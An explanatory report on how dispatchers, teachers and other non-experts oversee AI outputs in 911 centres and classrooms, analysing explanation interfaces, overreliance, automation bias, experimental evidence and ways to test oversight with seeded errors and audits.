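# Human oversight of AI by non-experts in emergency response and classrooms

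## Who checks the AI, and what explanations are meant to do for them

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks an AI system's output and can correct the output or stop the system. In emergency response and schools, that person is rarely an AI specialist. A dispatcher, a teacher, a student, or someone phoning for help may have to catch the system's mistakes because they are the one looking at its output. Designers often add an on-screen explanation, on the theory that a person who can see why the AI gave an answer can also see when the answer is wrong.

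Sumter County in Florida handles about 80,000 calls a year. According to the Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance*, its 911 centre uses a Motorola system that transcribes and summarises every incoming call. The system can also flag words such as "cardiac arrest" or "shooting", so that responders can set off while the operator is still asking questions. In a hypothetical call, a man says that his father has fallen in the kitchen and feels dizzy, and that he had a cardiac arrest two years ago. The system flags "cardiac arrest", and the dispatcher has a few seconds to decide whether the father's heart has stopped or whether he is conscious and the words refer to his medical history.

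Teachers face a slower version of the problem. Suppose a teacher has thirty essays to return, and an AI tool has drafted comments and a suggested grade for each. One comment reads "You do not address any counterargument," but the student did address one in the third paragraph, without labeling it. The teacher will catch the mistake if she rereads that paragraph, but she probably won't reread it if the previous twelve comments were fine and it is late at night. Teachers seem to like these tools. In Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), 57% said that AI improves the quality of their grading and feedback. That figure reflects teachers' own impressions and doesn't measure how many wrong comments reached students.

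An overseer is anyone who checks the AI's output, including the dispatcher and the teacher. The explanation interface is the part of the screen that shows the overseer why the AI gave its output or how far to trust it. For the dispatcher, it may be only the flagged words in the transcript.

Both scenes have a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, change or reject an AI output before it takes effect. Intrado (2026), which sells emergency call technology, presents this as the rule for 911 work and says no AI system may dispatch resources or close an incident without explicit human authorization. Seattle's fire department appears to follow this rule. According to NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, an AI tool there suggests which medical callers could go to a nurse line, and city officials have told critics that dispatchers make the final decision. NewsBreak produced this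 summary partly with AI tools, so it is a weak source.

With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office tested its call-answering service, Hyper, this way before launching it on the non-emergency line in March 2026. According to the trade site Police1, staff let Hyper take live calls for five minutes at a time, then ten, then a few hours, and could intervene throughout. Hyper now runs around the clock and answers up to 20% of non-emergency calls.

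Staff may have little time to supervise an AI tool while it is in use. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) describes a tool in New Orleans that screens duplicate reports of car crashes. Staff can activate it only when every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash already reported. Callers with a different emergency go through to a person. This use is narrow and fairly cautious, but it means the tool runs only when no call-taker is free to supervise it. Some of the checking then falls to callers, who have to make clear if they are reporting a different crash.

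### Trained operators and lay users

In this field, a non-expert is an overseer without expertise in AI. The term includes trained operators, such as dispatchers and teachers, who know the subject of the decision, and lay users, such as callers and students, who often do not.

Craighead County, Arkansas, put an AI agent nicknamed "Lezle" on its non-emergency line, where it took close to 5,000 calls in nearly two months and handled more than half of them without a dispatcher. Early on, it told some people who called about a car crash to file a report online. In *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*, Taylor quotes the dispatcher Terra Summers, who says this was wrong because the county sends an officer to any car accident. Summers could see the mistake without an explanation from the software because she knew the rule. A driver reporting a crash is unlikely to know it, and the instruction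 sounds like something a sheriff's office would ask for.

Students are often in the driver's position. They ask an AI tool about photosynthesis because they don't yet understand it, so they can't easily compare the tool's answer with what they know. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026) reports a finding by the research organisation RAND that the share of American middle school, high school and college students using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025.

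The same person can also move between the two groups within a shift. Even an experienced dispatcher is a lay user when she reads an AI translation of what a caller said in Vietnamese, if she doesn't speak the language.

### How common these systems are in 2026

The most recent figure for call centres comes from the State of AI in Public Safety survey, which EMS1, a trade news site in the Lexipol Media Group, published in December 2026. *Survey* (Carey, 2026) reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on responses from 740 emergency communications professionals. This figure combines centres that run AI on live calls with centres that are still looking at products. The respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

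Other estimates of AI use fall on both sides of 42%. Intrado reports that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI. In PowerDMS's *AI in Public Safety* (2026), a survey by another vendor, 22.8% of 1,975 staff had used AI to support operations, but the sample also included police, prison and fire staff. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* cites an earlier survey of call centres that also reports 42%, but that figure is the share of centres that did not yet use AI and were interested in doing so. Among the centres that had adopted AI, one in four used it for live transcription, 19% used it for translation, and 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants.

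AI use is more common among teachers. In a nationally representative EdWeek Research Center survey of 590 US teachers, conducted between August and October 2026, 62% said they use AI tools in their classrooms a little, some or a lot. The share was 34% in 2023 and 61% in 2025, according to Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026). Gallup's *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) gives a similar figure of 59% of school educators for the previous year. A survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, found 85% for the 2024–25 school year, as GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports. Differences in what the surveys counted as use could explain part of that gap.

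The 42% and 62% figures cannot be compared directly, because one counts workplaces, including those only thinking about AI, while the other counts individuals who already use it. "Use" in a school also includes making worksheets, which a teacher reads before anyone else and where mistakes do little harm.

### What an explanation can consist of

Five kinds turn up most often. The examples below continue the two opening scenes.

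- A rationale consists of reasons in ordinary language that the AI writes for its own output. Example: "Possible cardiac arrest: caller describes an elderly man who has collapsed."
- Highlighted input marks the part of the material that counted most towards the output. Example: the words "cardiac arrest" in yellow in the running transcript.
- A confidence figure puts a number on how likely the output is to be right. Example: "Cardiac arrest, 71%."
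- A source or piece of evidence lets the overseer look at what the output rests on. Example: the line of the marking scheme about counterarguments, next to the comment on the essay.
- A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?" Example: "B and not A, because the essay does not discuss an opposing view."

These explanations help the overseer in different ways. The highlighted words let the dispatcher compare the flag with a sentence she heard ten seconds ago. The contrastive explanation prompts the teacher to look for an opposing view, which she would find in this case. The dispatcher can use a 71% score on its own to decide how carefully to check the flag, but it gives her nothing specific to compare with the call.

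A rationale can read well and still be hard to verify. It may be faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the output, or it may only sound plausible, and a convincing one can mislead. This problem hardly arises with a simple keyword alert, because the highlighted word is what triggered the flag. But when a large language model writes three sentences explaining a grade it gave, there is no guarantee that they report what produced the grade.

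### From explanation to override

The case for explanations assumes that the overseer will read the explanation, understand from it what the output is based on, notice when this basis does not fit the case, and override the AI. Each step assumes something about the overseer's time, knowledge or authority that designers usually leave unstated.

Reading an explanation takes time that a call centre may not have. Mother Jones' *America's 911 system is in the throes of its own emergency* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of callers wait on hold every year, partly because dispatch centres are short of staff. A dispatcher who stops to read a rationale keeps the next caller waiting. The time and effort an overseer needs to check whether an output is right is called verification cost. Teachers face it too, since two extra minutes on each of thirty essays add up to an hour. In Brenan's figures,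 64% of educators who use AI say it gives them more time for the work they care about most, but careful checking uses up some of that time.

To understand the basis of an output, a person needs to know a little about the AI. The dispatcher doesn't need to know how speech recognition works, but someone has to have told her that the alert responds to words, regardless of whether the cardiac arrest happened today or two years ago. Otherwise, the yellow highlight looks like a diagnosis. This kind of preparation is patchy in schools. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey, only about half of teachers had received any training or information about AI from someone at their school.

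Noticing the mismatch takes knowledge of the case and of the work, so a well-trained operator has the advantage here. Cottrell and Hsiung argue in *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave of public safety* that every investment in AI-assisted call handling assumes a trained, capable person at the console, and that an undertrained one may feed bad data into systems the whole agency relies on. A lay user is most likely to fail at this step. The Craighead County driver could have fully understood an honest explanation ("minor accidents: online form") and still have had no way of knowing that the county handles them differently.

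Overseers need the authority to override an AI system, and they have to believe that they have it. In San Diego County, some dispatchers worried that they needed permission from Hyper, an AI system, to send a deputy to an incident. The sheriff's office never intended Hyper to act as a dispatcher, and Captain Nathan Rowley, who runs the communications centre, conceded that the office could have explained the system better to its own staff. A dispatcher who thinks she lacks the authority to overrule the software will not do so, whatever is on the screen and whatever duties the law places on her. Few teachers have official rules that settle whether they have this authority. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, reports on a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers in February and March 2026. Only 18% had received any formal guidance on AI from school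 administrators. Another 48% had only informal guidance, such as a conversation or a shared norm, and 34% had none. On grading and feedback, 58% had no guidance of either kind. Those teachers can reject a grade the AI suggests or accept it without checking it, and nobody has told them which outputs they have to check.

Because the steps come one after another, small losses add up. Let *r* be the chance that the overseer reads the explanation, and *u*, *n* and *o* the chances that she then understands it, notices the error and overrides the output, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. The explanation leads her to reject a wrong output with probability *r* × *u* × *n* × *o*. If, for illustration, each is 0.9, which is generous for a busy shift, the product is about 0.66, so this route misses about a third of the errors. The formula leaves out errors that people catch without an explanation,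 as Summers did in Arkansas. A fair test of an explanation therefore has to measure how many *more* mistakes overseers catch with it than without it.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

When the chain breaks, the usual result is overreliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. The dispatcher treats a dizzy man as a cardiac arrest, or the teacher sends home the AI's mistaken comment about a missing counterargument. The opposite failure is underreliance, where someone decides wrongly because they reject the AI when it is right. For example, a dispatcher who has seen six false "cardiac arrest" flags since midnight may dismiss a seventh that is real.

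| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer follows it | Right decision | Overreliance |
| The overseer rejects it | Underreliance, if her own decision is wrong | Right decision only if her own answer is right |

The bottom right cell, where a person rightly overrides the AI but still makes a wrong decision, is easy to forget. For example, a chemistry student can rightly distrust an AI answer and replace it with a wrong answer of her own.

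Automation bias is a person's tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including their own judgement. It is one of several causes of overreliance. The teacher who remembers the third paragraph and still defers to the tool shows automation bias. If she defers because she had no time to reread the paragraph, her reliance is just as wrong, but having fewer essays to mark might help her, while a warning about bias would not.

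Reducing one of these two failures can also increase the other. A screen that makes dispatchers more suspicious of every flag will reduce overreliance but may increase underreliance, and on an emergency line, underreliance can make an ambulance leave late.

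## Measuring whether the human check improves decisions

A human overseer corrects some of the AI's wrong outputs but also changes some right ones to wrong ones. If accuracy is all that matters, the check is worth having when she makes more corrections than errors. For a task with only two possible answers, such as "cardiac arrest or not", we can work this out from three numbers.

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of its outputs that are right. Let *o* now stand for the rate of overreliance: among the outputs that are wrong, the share where the overseer ends up with the same wrong answer. Let *u* stand for the rate of underreliance: among the outputs that are right, the share where she ends up with a wrong answer. The person and the AI together are then right this often:

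joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

The first term counts the right outputs that the overseer accepted, and the second counts the wrong outputs that she corrected. The formula is simple because rejecting a wrong "yes" always gives a right "no". In open-ended work such as essay comments, a correction can itself be wrong, so 1 − *o* has to count only the right corrections.

Without a check, accuracy would be *a*. Subtracting *a* from the joint accuracy shows that the check beats the AI alone only if

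(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) > *a* × *u*

A human check improves decisions if the overseer corrects more errors than she introduces by rejecting good outputs. An AI that is right 80% of the time produces four right outputs for every wrong one, so she has to be four times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one just to break even.

### An experiment with tutors

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment from Carnegie Mellon University that supplies all three numbers. Forty-seven trained tutors and 48 people recruited through the website Prolific took a short lesson on praise, then judged 20 items on each of five screens. Each item showed what a tutor had said to a student who had just solved a maths problem, and participants judged whether it was effective praise, defined as sincere, specific praise that credits effort and not talent. One screen showed no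 AI output. The other four showed GPT-4's verdict alone, with a rationale, with highlighted words, or with both. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 0.8, so it was right about 16 of the 20 items on each screen.

Each cell in the table gives the figure for trained tutors first, then the figure for online participants. For the screen without AI, the overreliance column gives the share of wrong answers on items the AI would have got wrong, and the underreliance column gives the share of wrong answers on items the AI would have got right.

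| Screen | Accuracy (%) | Overreliance (%) | Underreliance (%) | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6 / 71.4 | 51.6 / 53.6 | 25.1 / 22.3 | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Label only | 70.3 / 74.2 | 66.0 / 75.5 | 20.6 / 13.4 | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Label and rationale | 72.6 / 74.8 | 75.0 / 79.7 | 15.6 / 11.5 | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Label and highlighting | 70.7 / 76.2 | 65.4 / 79.2 | 20.2 / 9.9 | 11.1 / 12.6 |
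| Label, rationale and highlighting | 72.9 / 76.8 | 71.8 / 83.9 | 16.0 / 8.3 | 11.9 / 12.1 |

Tutors who saw a label and a rationale had an overreliance rate of 75%, so they corrected a quarter of the wrong labels. Wrong labels were 20% of the total, so these corrections contributed 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the tutors' accuracy of 0.726. The other 0.676 came from right labels they let stand. Dividing that by 0.8, the share of labels that were right, gives 0.845, which implies an underreliance rate of about 15.5%. Chen and colleagues measured 15.6%. For tutors who saw only the label, the same calculation gives 20.6%, matching the measured rate.

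Tutors with a rationale therefore corrected 5% of all outputs and changed 12.5% from right to wrong. In a set of 20, they fixed one of the AI's four errors and overturned two or three of its 16 correct labels. Clicking "agree" every time would have given them a score of 80%, which neither group reached on any screen.

Adding the rationale to the bare label raised the tutors' accuracy by 2.3 percentage points and their overreliance by 9 points. Chen and colleagues tested significance on both groups together and found that the rationale raised overreliance and lowered underreliance. The p-value was 0.004 for each, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about four times in a thousand if the rationale had no effect. Highlighting had no significant effect on either, and neither kind of explanation had a significant effect on accuracy. The simplest reading is that the rationale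 made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not the AI was right.

Tutors also spent about four and a half seconds longer on each item when they had a rationale to read, and online participants spent five seconds longer. This was an increase of roughly 75% per item, and the accompanying gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

The 75% figure overstates how persuasive the AI was. Tutors working without the AI still misjudged 51.6% of the items it got wrong, about the same as a coin toss. The label and rationale together account for about 23 of the 75 percentage points, and the rationale alone for nine. Tutors working alone misjudged only 25% of the items that the AI judged correctly, so the AI tended to fail on items that people also found hard, which makes a human check much less useful.

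Averaged over all five screens, the online participants scored 74.7% and the trained tutors 71.2%, a significant difference, although the two groups did about equally well without AI. The online participants followed the AI more, with more overreliance (74.4% against 66.0%) and less underreliance (13.1% against 19.5%). This helps when the AI is right four times in five, but it would not help with a much weaker AI. On the highlighting screen, where the two groups' accuracy differed most, the tutors would have been more accurate if the AI had been right less than about 57% of the time, assuming that everyone kept rejecting labels at the same rates.

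These results don't show that expertise is a handicap. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and their training gave them no visible advantage at this task even without AI. The AI was also right on the first five items of every screen, because the researchers did not want early errors to destroy people's confidence in it. This may have led participants to trust it more than they otherwise would have.

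### Acceptance rates

An acceptance rate is the share of AI outputs that overseers approve. It is easy to collect because software can log it without anyone knowing the right answers. For the same reason, the rate alone doesn't measure whether the check works.

The tutors who saw a rationale accepted three quarters of the AI's wrong labels and rejected nearly a sixth of its right ones. Because the AI was right 80% of the time, they agreed with about 83% of its labels overall (0.8 × 0.844 + 0.2 × 0.75). On a dashboard that showed only those two percentages, their trust would look almost perfectly judged to a manager.

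In an extreme example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow two thirds of its recommendations. Their joint accuracy can be anything from 33% to 100%, depending on which third they reject. In the trial of Google's LearnLM in British classrooms, tutors approved most of the AI's drafted messages with little or no editing, but that rate alone doesn't show whether the drafts were good or the tutors were careless. A rising approval rate could likewise mean that the AI has improved or that the overseers have stopped checking its work.

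### As the AI gets better

If overreliance stays at the tutors' 75% while the AI improves, the check does more harm than good once underreliance exceeds (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) / *a*.

| AI accuracy | Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Of these, corrected | Highest tolerable underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 50 | 6.3% |
| 90% | 100 | 25 | 2.8% |
| 95% | 50 | 12–13 | 1.3% |
| 98% | 20 | 5 | 0.5% |

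When a model is 98% accurate, it gets 980 of 1,000 outputs right, and an overseer who corrects five errors but spoils more than five right outputs lowers the overall accuracy. A check that helped with last year's model can therefore do harm with a more accurate one this year, even if the same people do it just as well.

They probably won't do it the same way, though, because people behave differently when errors become rare. Most of the evidence comes from visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-rayed bag or a tumour in a scan. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known result, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

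Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They separated two possible causes of the extra misses, a reduced ability to tell targets from everything else and a greater readiness to answer "nothing there". Almost all of the change was in readiness, which shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, while the ability to tell targets apart did not change reliably. The shift in readiness is very large, but the true figure may be lower because smaller studies reported bigger shifts. Professional radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices.

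For an overseer, the rare target is an AI error, and "nothing there" means approving the output. If overseers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, a better model will raise overreliance above the 75% in the table and lower underreliance. Leaning towards approval is reasonable for someone who meets one error in fifty outputs, because she will spoil fewer good ones. But it is a bad strategy when a missed error does much more harm than a needless correction, as it does on an emergency line. The experiments used letters, X-rays and scans, so applying their results to call transcripts or essay comments is an inference, but an overseer reading her two-hundredth correct transcript seems to be in much the same position as a baggage screener.

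Adding more checkers may not solve this, because if most of them make the same mistake, a majority vote keeps it. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data for systems that look for rare events. Both individuals and the pooled judgement of a crowd missed more targets as the targets got rarer. In one experiment with targets in 10% of the items, individuals missed more than half of them, and pooling more judgements did not reduce the misses.

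### When some errors cost more than others

So far, every error has counted the same. A human check that lowers unweighted accuracy can still improve decisions if the errors it catches are worse than the ones it adds.

Suppose an AI listens to 1,000 emergency calls, 20 of them about cardiac arrests. It misses five arrests and raises 15 false alarms, so it is right on 980 calls. The dispatchers catch two of the five missed arrests and leave the false alarms alone, but they also send 20 ambulances to people who are not in cardiac arrest. Accuracy falls from 98% to 96.2%, but two more people in cardiac arrest get help. The check is worth it if missing an arrest is more than ten times as bad as a wasted trip. Most people would accept that trade, unless the trips left a district without an ambulance.

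In general, let *C* be the average harm that a correction prevents and *S* the average harm that a spoiled output causes. The check pays if

(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) × *C* > *a* × *u* × *S*

For the tutors with a rationale, *C* therefore has to be about two and a half times *S*. An organisation should choose its ratio before it sees the results, because afterwards someone can find a ratio that justifies almost any check.

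The overseer's time is a cost too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model in which the chance of finding an error grows with the minutes spent looking. Checking stops paying when the AI's error rate falls below

time to find an error / (cost of an error that gets through − time to fix it)

with everything in minutes. In Lijo's example, an overseer needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, and an error that gets through costs 600 minutes of someone's work later. Checking then pays as long as the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. A teacher checking comments on a practice worksheet might need two minutes to find an error and one to fix it, and lose 21 minutes if it reached the class. The threshold would then be 10%, and she could reasonably stop reading every comment well before the AI was perfect. A missed cardiac arrest costs so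 much that the threshold is close to zero.

The model also predicts that if an overseer knows the AI's error rate and weighs the effort of checking against the harm of missed errors, she will check less as the AI improves. This would save her time but leave the share of errors in the final work unchanged, until checking was no longer worthwhile. Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not people, so it can help describe this tradeoff for dispatchers and teachers but is not a finding about them.

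### Results across many experiments

The tutors' result is typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output (human-in-the-loop). People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 standard deviations than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

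The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between set options, as a dispatcher does when deciding whether a call is about a cardiac arrest. When the AI alone was better than people alone, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI, but when people were better, it outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same 73% accuracy for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is four points below the AI alone. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They must therefore have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that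 people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an agency should find out how well its staff do without the AI before asking them to check it.

Most of the studies in this analysis predate today's language models, and the loss varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the loss again when they pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results because most studies didn't measure how the AI did alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers.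 The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check and not a proper reliability study. The experiments also differ widely, so neither average is much use for predicting the effect in a particular call centre or school.

The two syntheses seem to disagree about explanations. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 one, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This comparison is exploratory, and studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors. An explanation that persuades people to follow an AI that is mostly right will raise their accuracy above what they managed alone, even as they catch fewer of its mistakes. Chen and colleagues' figures are somewhat consistent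 with this. Distinguishing better checking from more agreement requires the rates of overreliance and underreliance, which a standardised average of task performance doesn't include.

### Setting up a test

A test of a check needs three conditions, with the same kinds of case in each:

1. People decide without AI.
2. People see the AI's output without an explanation.
3. People see the output with the explanation.

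The organisation should also score the AI alone on the same cases. Comparing the third condition with the AI alone shows what the human check adds, and comparing it with the second shows the effect of the explanation. The first condition shows which errors people would have made anyway. Without it, the organisation can't tell whether an overseer was misled by the AI or simply found the case hard.

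Cases or people should be randomly assigned to conditions, as in the Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial, where only some dispatchers saw an alert when the AI flagged a call. If the keenest teachers choose to use a new screen, the test can't separate the screen's effect from differences between the teachers.

In a stricter design, people give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when someone starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches to it. If the first answer and the advice agree, the test can't show whether the person relied on the AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study that revealed the information in stages, to separate the effect of the prediction from the added effect of the explanation. A test could collect an answer after each stage. Committing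 to an answer first may make people think harder than they would on a normal shift, so this design suits a trial better than routine monitoring.

#### Seeded errors

If the AI is right 98% of the time, waiting for its natural mistakes takes too long, and nobody may notice them when they occur. Testers can instead place known mistakes among the real outputs and count how many the overseers catch. Airports already do this with software that projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real luggage. Many countries require it and use the results to identify screeners who miss too much, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

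In a similar study of AI-written text by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). That is an overreliance rate of roughly 67% to 75%, about the same as the tutors', although the physicians certainly knew the subject.

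Seeded errors should resemble the system's real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that unrealistic threat images could make the airport system less effective. A screener can learn to recognise fakes by their odd edges without getting better at finding real threats. For a 911 centre, the best source of errors is a log of the software's past mistakes, such as mistaking a medical history for a current emergency. Testers should use recorded calls, because a seeded error in a live call could send help to the wrong place. Seeding a faulty comment on an essay is safer, if the software removes it before the student sees it.

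The rate of seeded errors also affects the result. If 2% of real outputs are wrong and the tester seeds errors into 20%, overseers will soon expect errors and look harder. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, measured this effect in students searching for rare letters. Inserting extra known targets raised detection of the real ones from about 69% to 74%. Detection of the letter that the researchers inserted most often rose from about 71% to 79%, while the improvement for the other letter was not significant. A heavily seeded test will therefore overstate how many errors people catch in ordinary work, mostly for the kinds of error in the test.

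This suggests using seeded errors to keep overseers alert as well as to test them, but the evidence that this works is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a laboratory study, found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies for missed targets tested in an earlier series, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and those also increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item was associated with a stronger bias towards answering "nothing there", perhaps because nearly every message confirmed that there was nothing to find. Telling overseers only about the seeded errors they missed should avoid this.

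Testers should also spread the errors out. If catching one error makes people check more carefully for a while, several in a row would make their oversight look better than it usually is. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recalled that a citation to a non-existent article had prompted more careful checking, but the interviews did not show how long such an effect lasts. The researchers then had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote code. Participants were often highly confident while they missed defects that caused no visible failure, so testers need to measure how carefully overseers check, not just ask them.

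#### How many errors are enough

Overseers who catch all 60 of 60 seeded errors could still have a true miss rate of about 5%. If people miss a share *m* of errors, the chance that they catch *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With *m* at 4.9% and *n* at 60, this chance is about 5%, the usual cut-off for ruling a value out. When overseers catch every error, dividing three by the number of errors gives the approximate upper limit on their miss rate, which is about 5% for 60 errors and 1% for 300. By the same rule, an organisation that wants to stop checking would have to audit 352 outputs and find no errors to show that the AI's error rate is below the 0.85% in Lijo's example.

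The estimate is less certain when overseers miss some errors. If they miss 15 of 60, the measured miss rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 37%. That is enough to show that the check misses a substantial share of errors, which may be all that many sites need to know.

Comparing two screens takes far more seeded errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 66% overreliance, a test needs about 400 per screen, if each judgement is independent. Chen and colleagues had 380 per screen across both groups, and they improved their chance of detecting a difference by having everyone use every screen. They reached 380 because one item in five was an error. At a realistic error rate of 2%, a test would need 20,000 outputs per screen to include 400 errors. One school can't do that, though a vendor or a group of districts could. A small site can raise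 the seeding rate, as long as it treats the resulting catch rate as a best case.

The number of overseers tested matters as well as the number of errors they are shown. Showing sixty errors to three dispatchers gives a fair estimate of how well those three catch errors, but a poor estimate for the night shift as a whole.

#### Auditing accepted and rejected outputs

Seeded errors measure overreliance, but they don't measure how often overseers reject correct outputs, and they can't uncover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. To find both, someone has to review a random sample of real outputs, including those the overseers accepted.

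The tutors' rates show why an auditor needs to check both accepted and rejected outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, the tutors would accept 825 and reject 175. Of the rejected outputs, 125 were right, so an auditor who looked only at those would conclude that the tutors were too suspicious. Checking only the accepted outputs would turn up 150 wrong ones and suggest that the tutors were too trusting. The auditor might then ask for more scepticism, which could lead the tutors to reject even more right outputs.

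Lijo recommends doing the audit after the work is finished, with an auditor who doesn't know which condition each case came from. It makes sense to hide the AI's answer and the overseer's decision too, since a fluent rationale may persuade the auditor as easily as it did the overseer. Some cases also have no undisputed answer. In Chen and colleagues' study, two experienced tutors labelled the praise and mostly agreed, but a learning scientist had to settle the rest. Essay grades will probably cause more disagreement, so two auditors should judge a shared sample separately and report how often they differ. In emergency calls, the answer often comes later, from the ambulance crew or the hospital, so a call centre that wants to know how many cardiac arrests its dispatchers missed has to arrange access to those records before the test begins.

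## Choosing what the screen shows

A three-condition test can show whether a screen helps, but someone first has to decide what goes on it. The dispatcher's alert could be just the words "possible cardiac arrest". The software could add an explanation, such as highlighting or a confidence figure, or answer her questions in a chat window. It could tell her to send an ambulance, or only report a feature of the call and leave the decision to her. It could also show its answer only after she has given hers.

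Designers have little evidence for choosing between these. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) notes that few user studies have compared different kinds of support for judging AI output. Most of the existing experiments ran online, with participants who were not responsible for a patient or pupil at the time.

### The cost of checking

Experiments have repeatedly found that explanations leave overreliance unchanged or make it worse. A common account is that people avoid effortful thinking and take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people weigh up whether checking is worth the effort. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only when it makes checking the AI's answer take less effort than working through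 the case alone.

A simplified version of the argument needs four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong output gets through, *T* the effort of thinking the case through, and *V* the verification cost when the overseer uses the explanation. Accepting the output without a look costs *p* × *L* on average. Suppose that thinking and checking both always reveal the right answer, and that the overseer picks the cheapest option. The explanation then helps her catch more errors only if

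*V* < *p* × *L* < *T*

If *T* is smaller than *p* × *L*, she already thinks every case through, so there is no overreliance to reduce. If *V* is larger than *p* × *L*, checking isn't worth the effort, so she accepts the output unchecked.

Suppose one in ten AI comments on essays is wrong, and a wrong comment takes the teacher 20 minutes to sort out later. Accepting a comment without checking it then loses her two minutes on average. Rereading the essay to check the comment takes four minutes, so she skips it. If the comment linked to the paragraph it was about, checking might take 20 seconds, and she would probably do it.

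Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes, in five studies across which 731 people took part. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and an AI's suggestion for the real one. The researchers simulated the AI and made it right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. The explanation was a coloured line from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

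The first study (340 people) varied the size of the maze. The line made no reliable difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where people could easily find the exit themselves, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the 25 by 25 mazes but did not find one, and they suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough.

In the second study, another group got the same path in words ("left, up, right"). Their overreliance was about the same as with no explanation, and higher than with the line in both medium and large mazes. The words contained the same information as the line but took more work to follow square by square.

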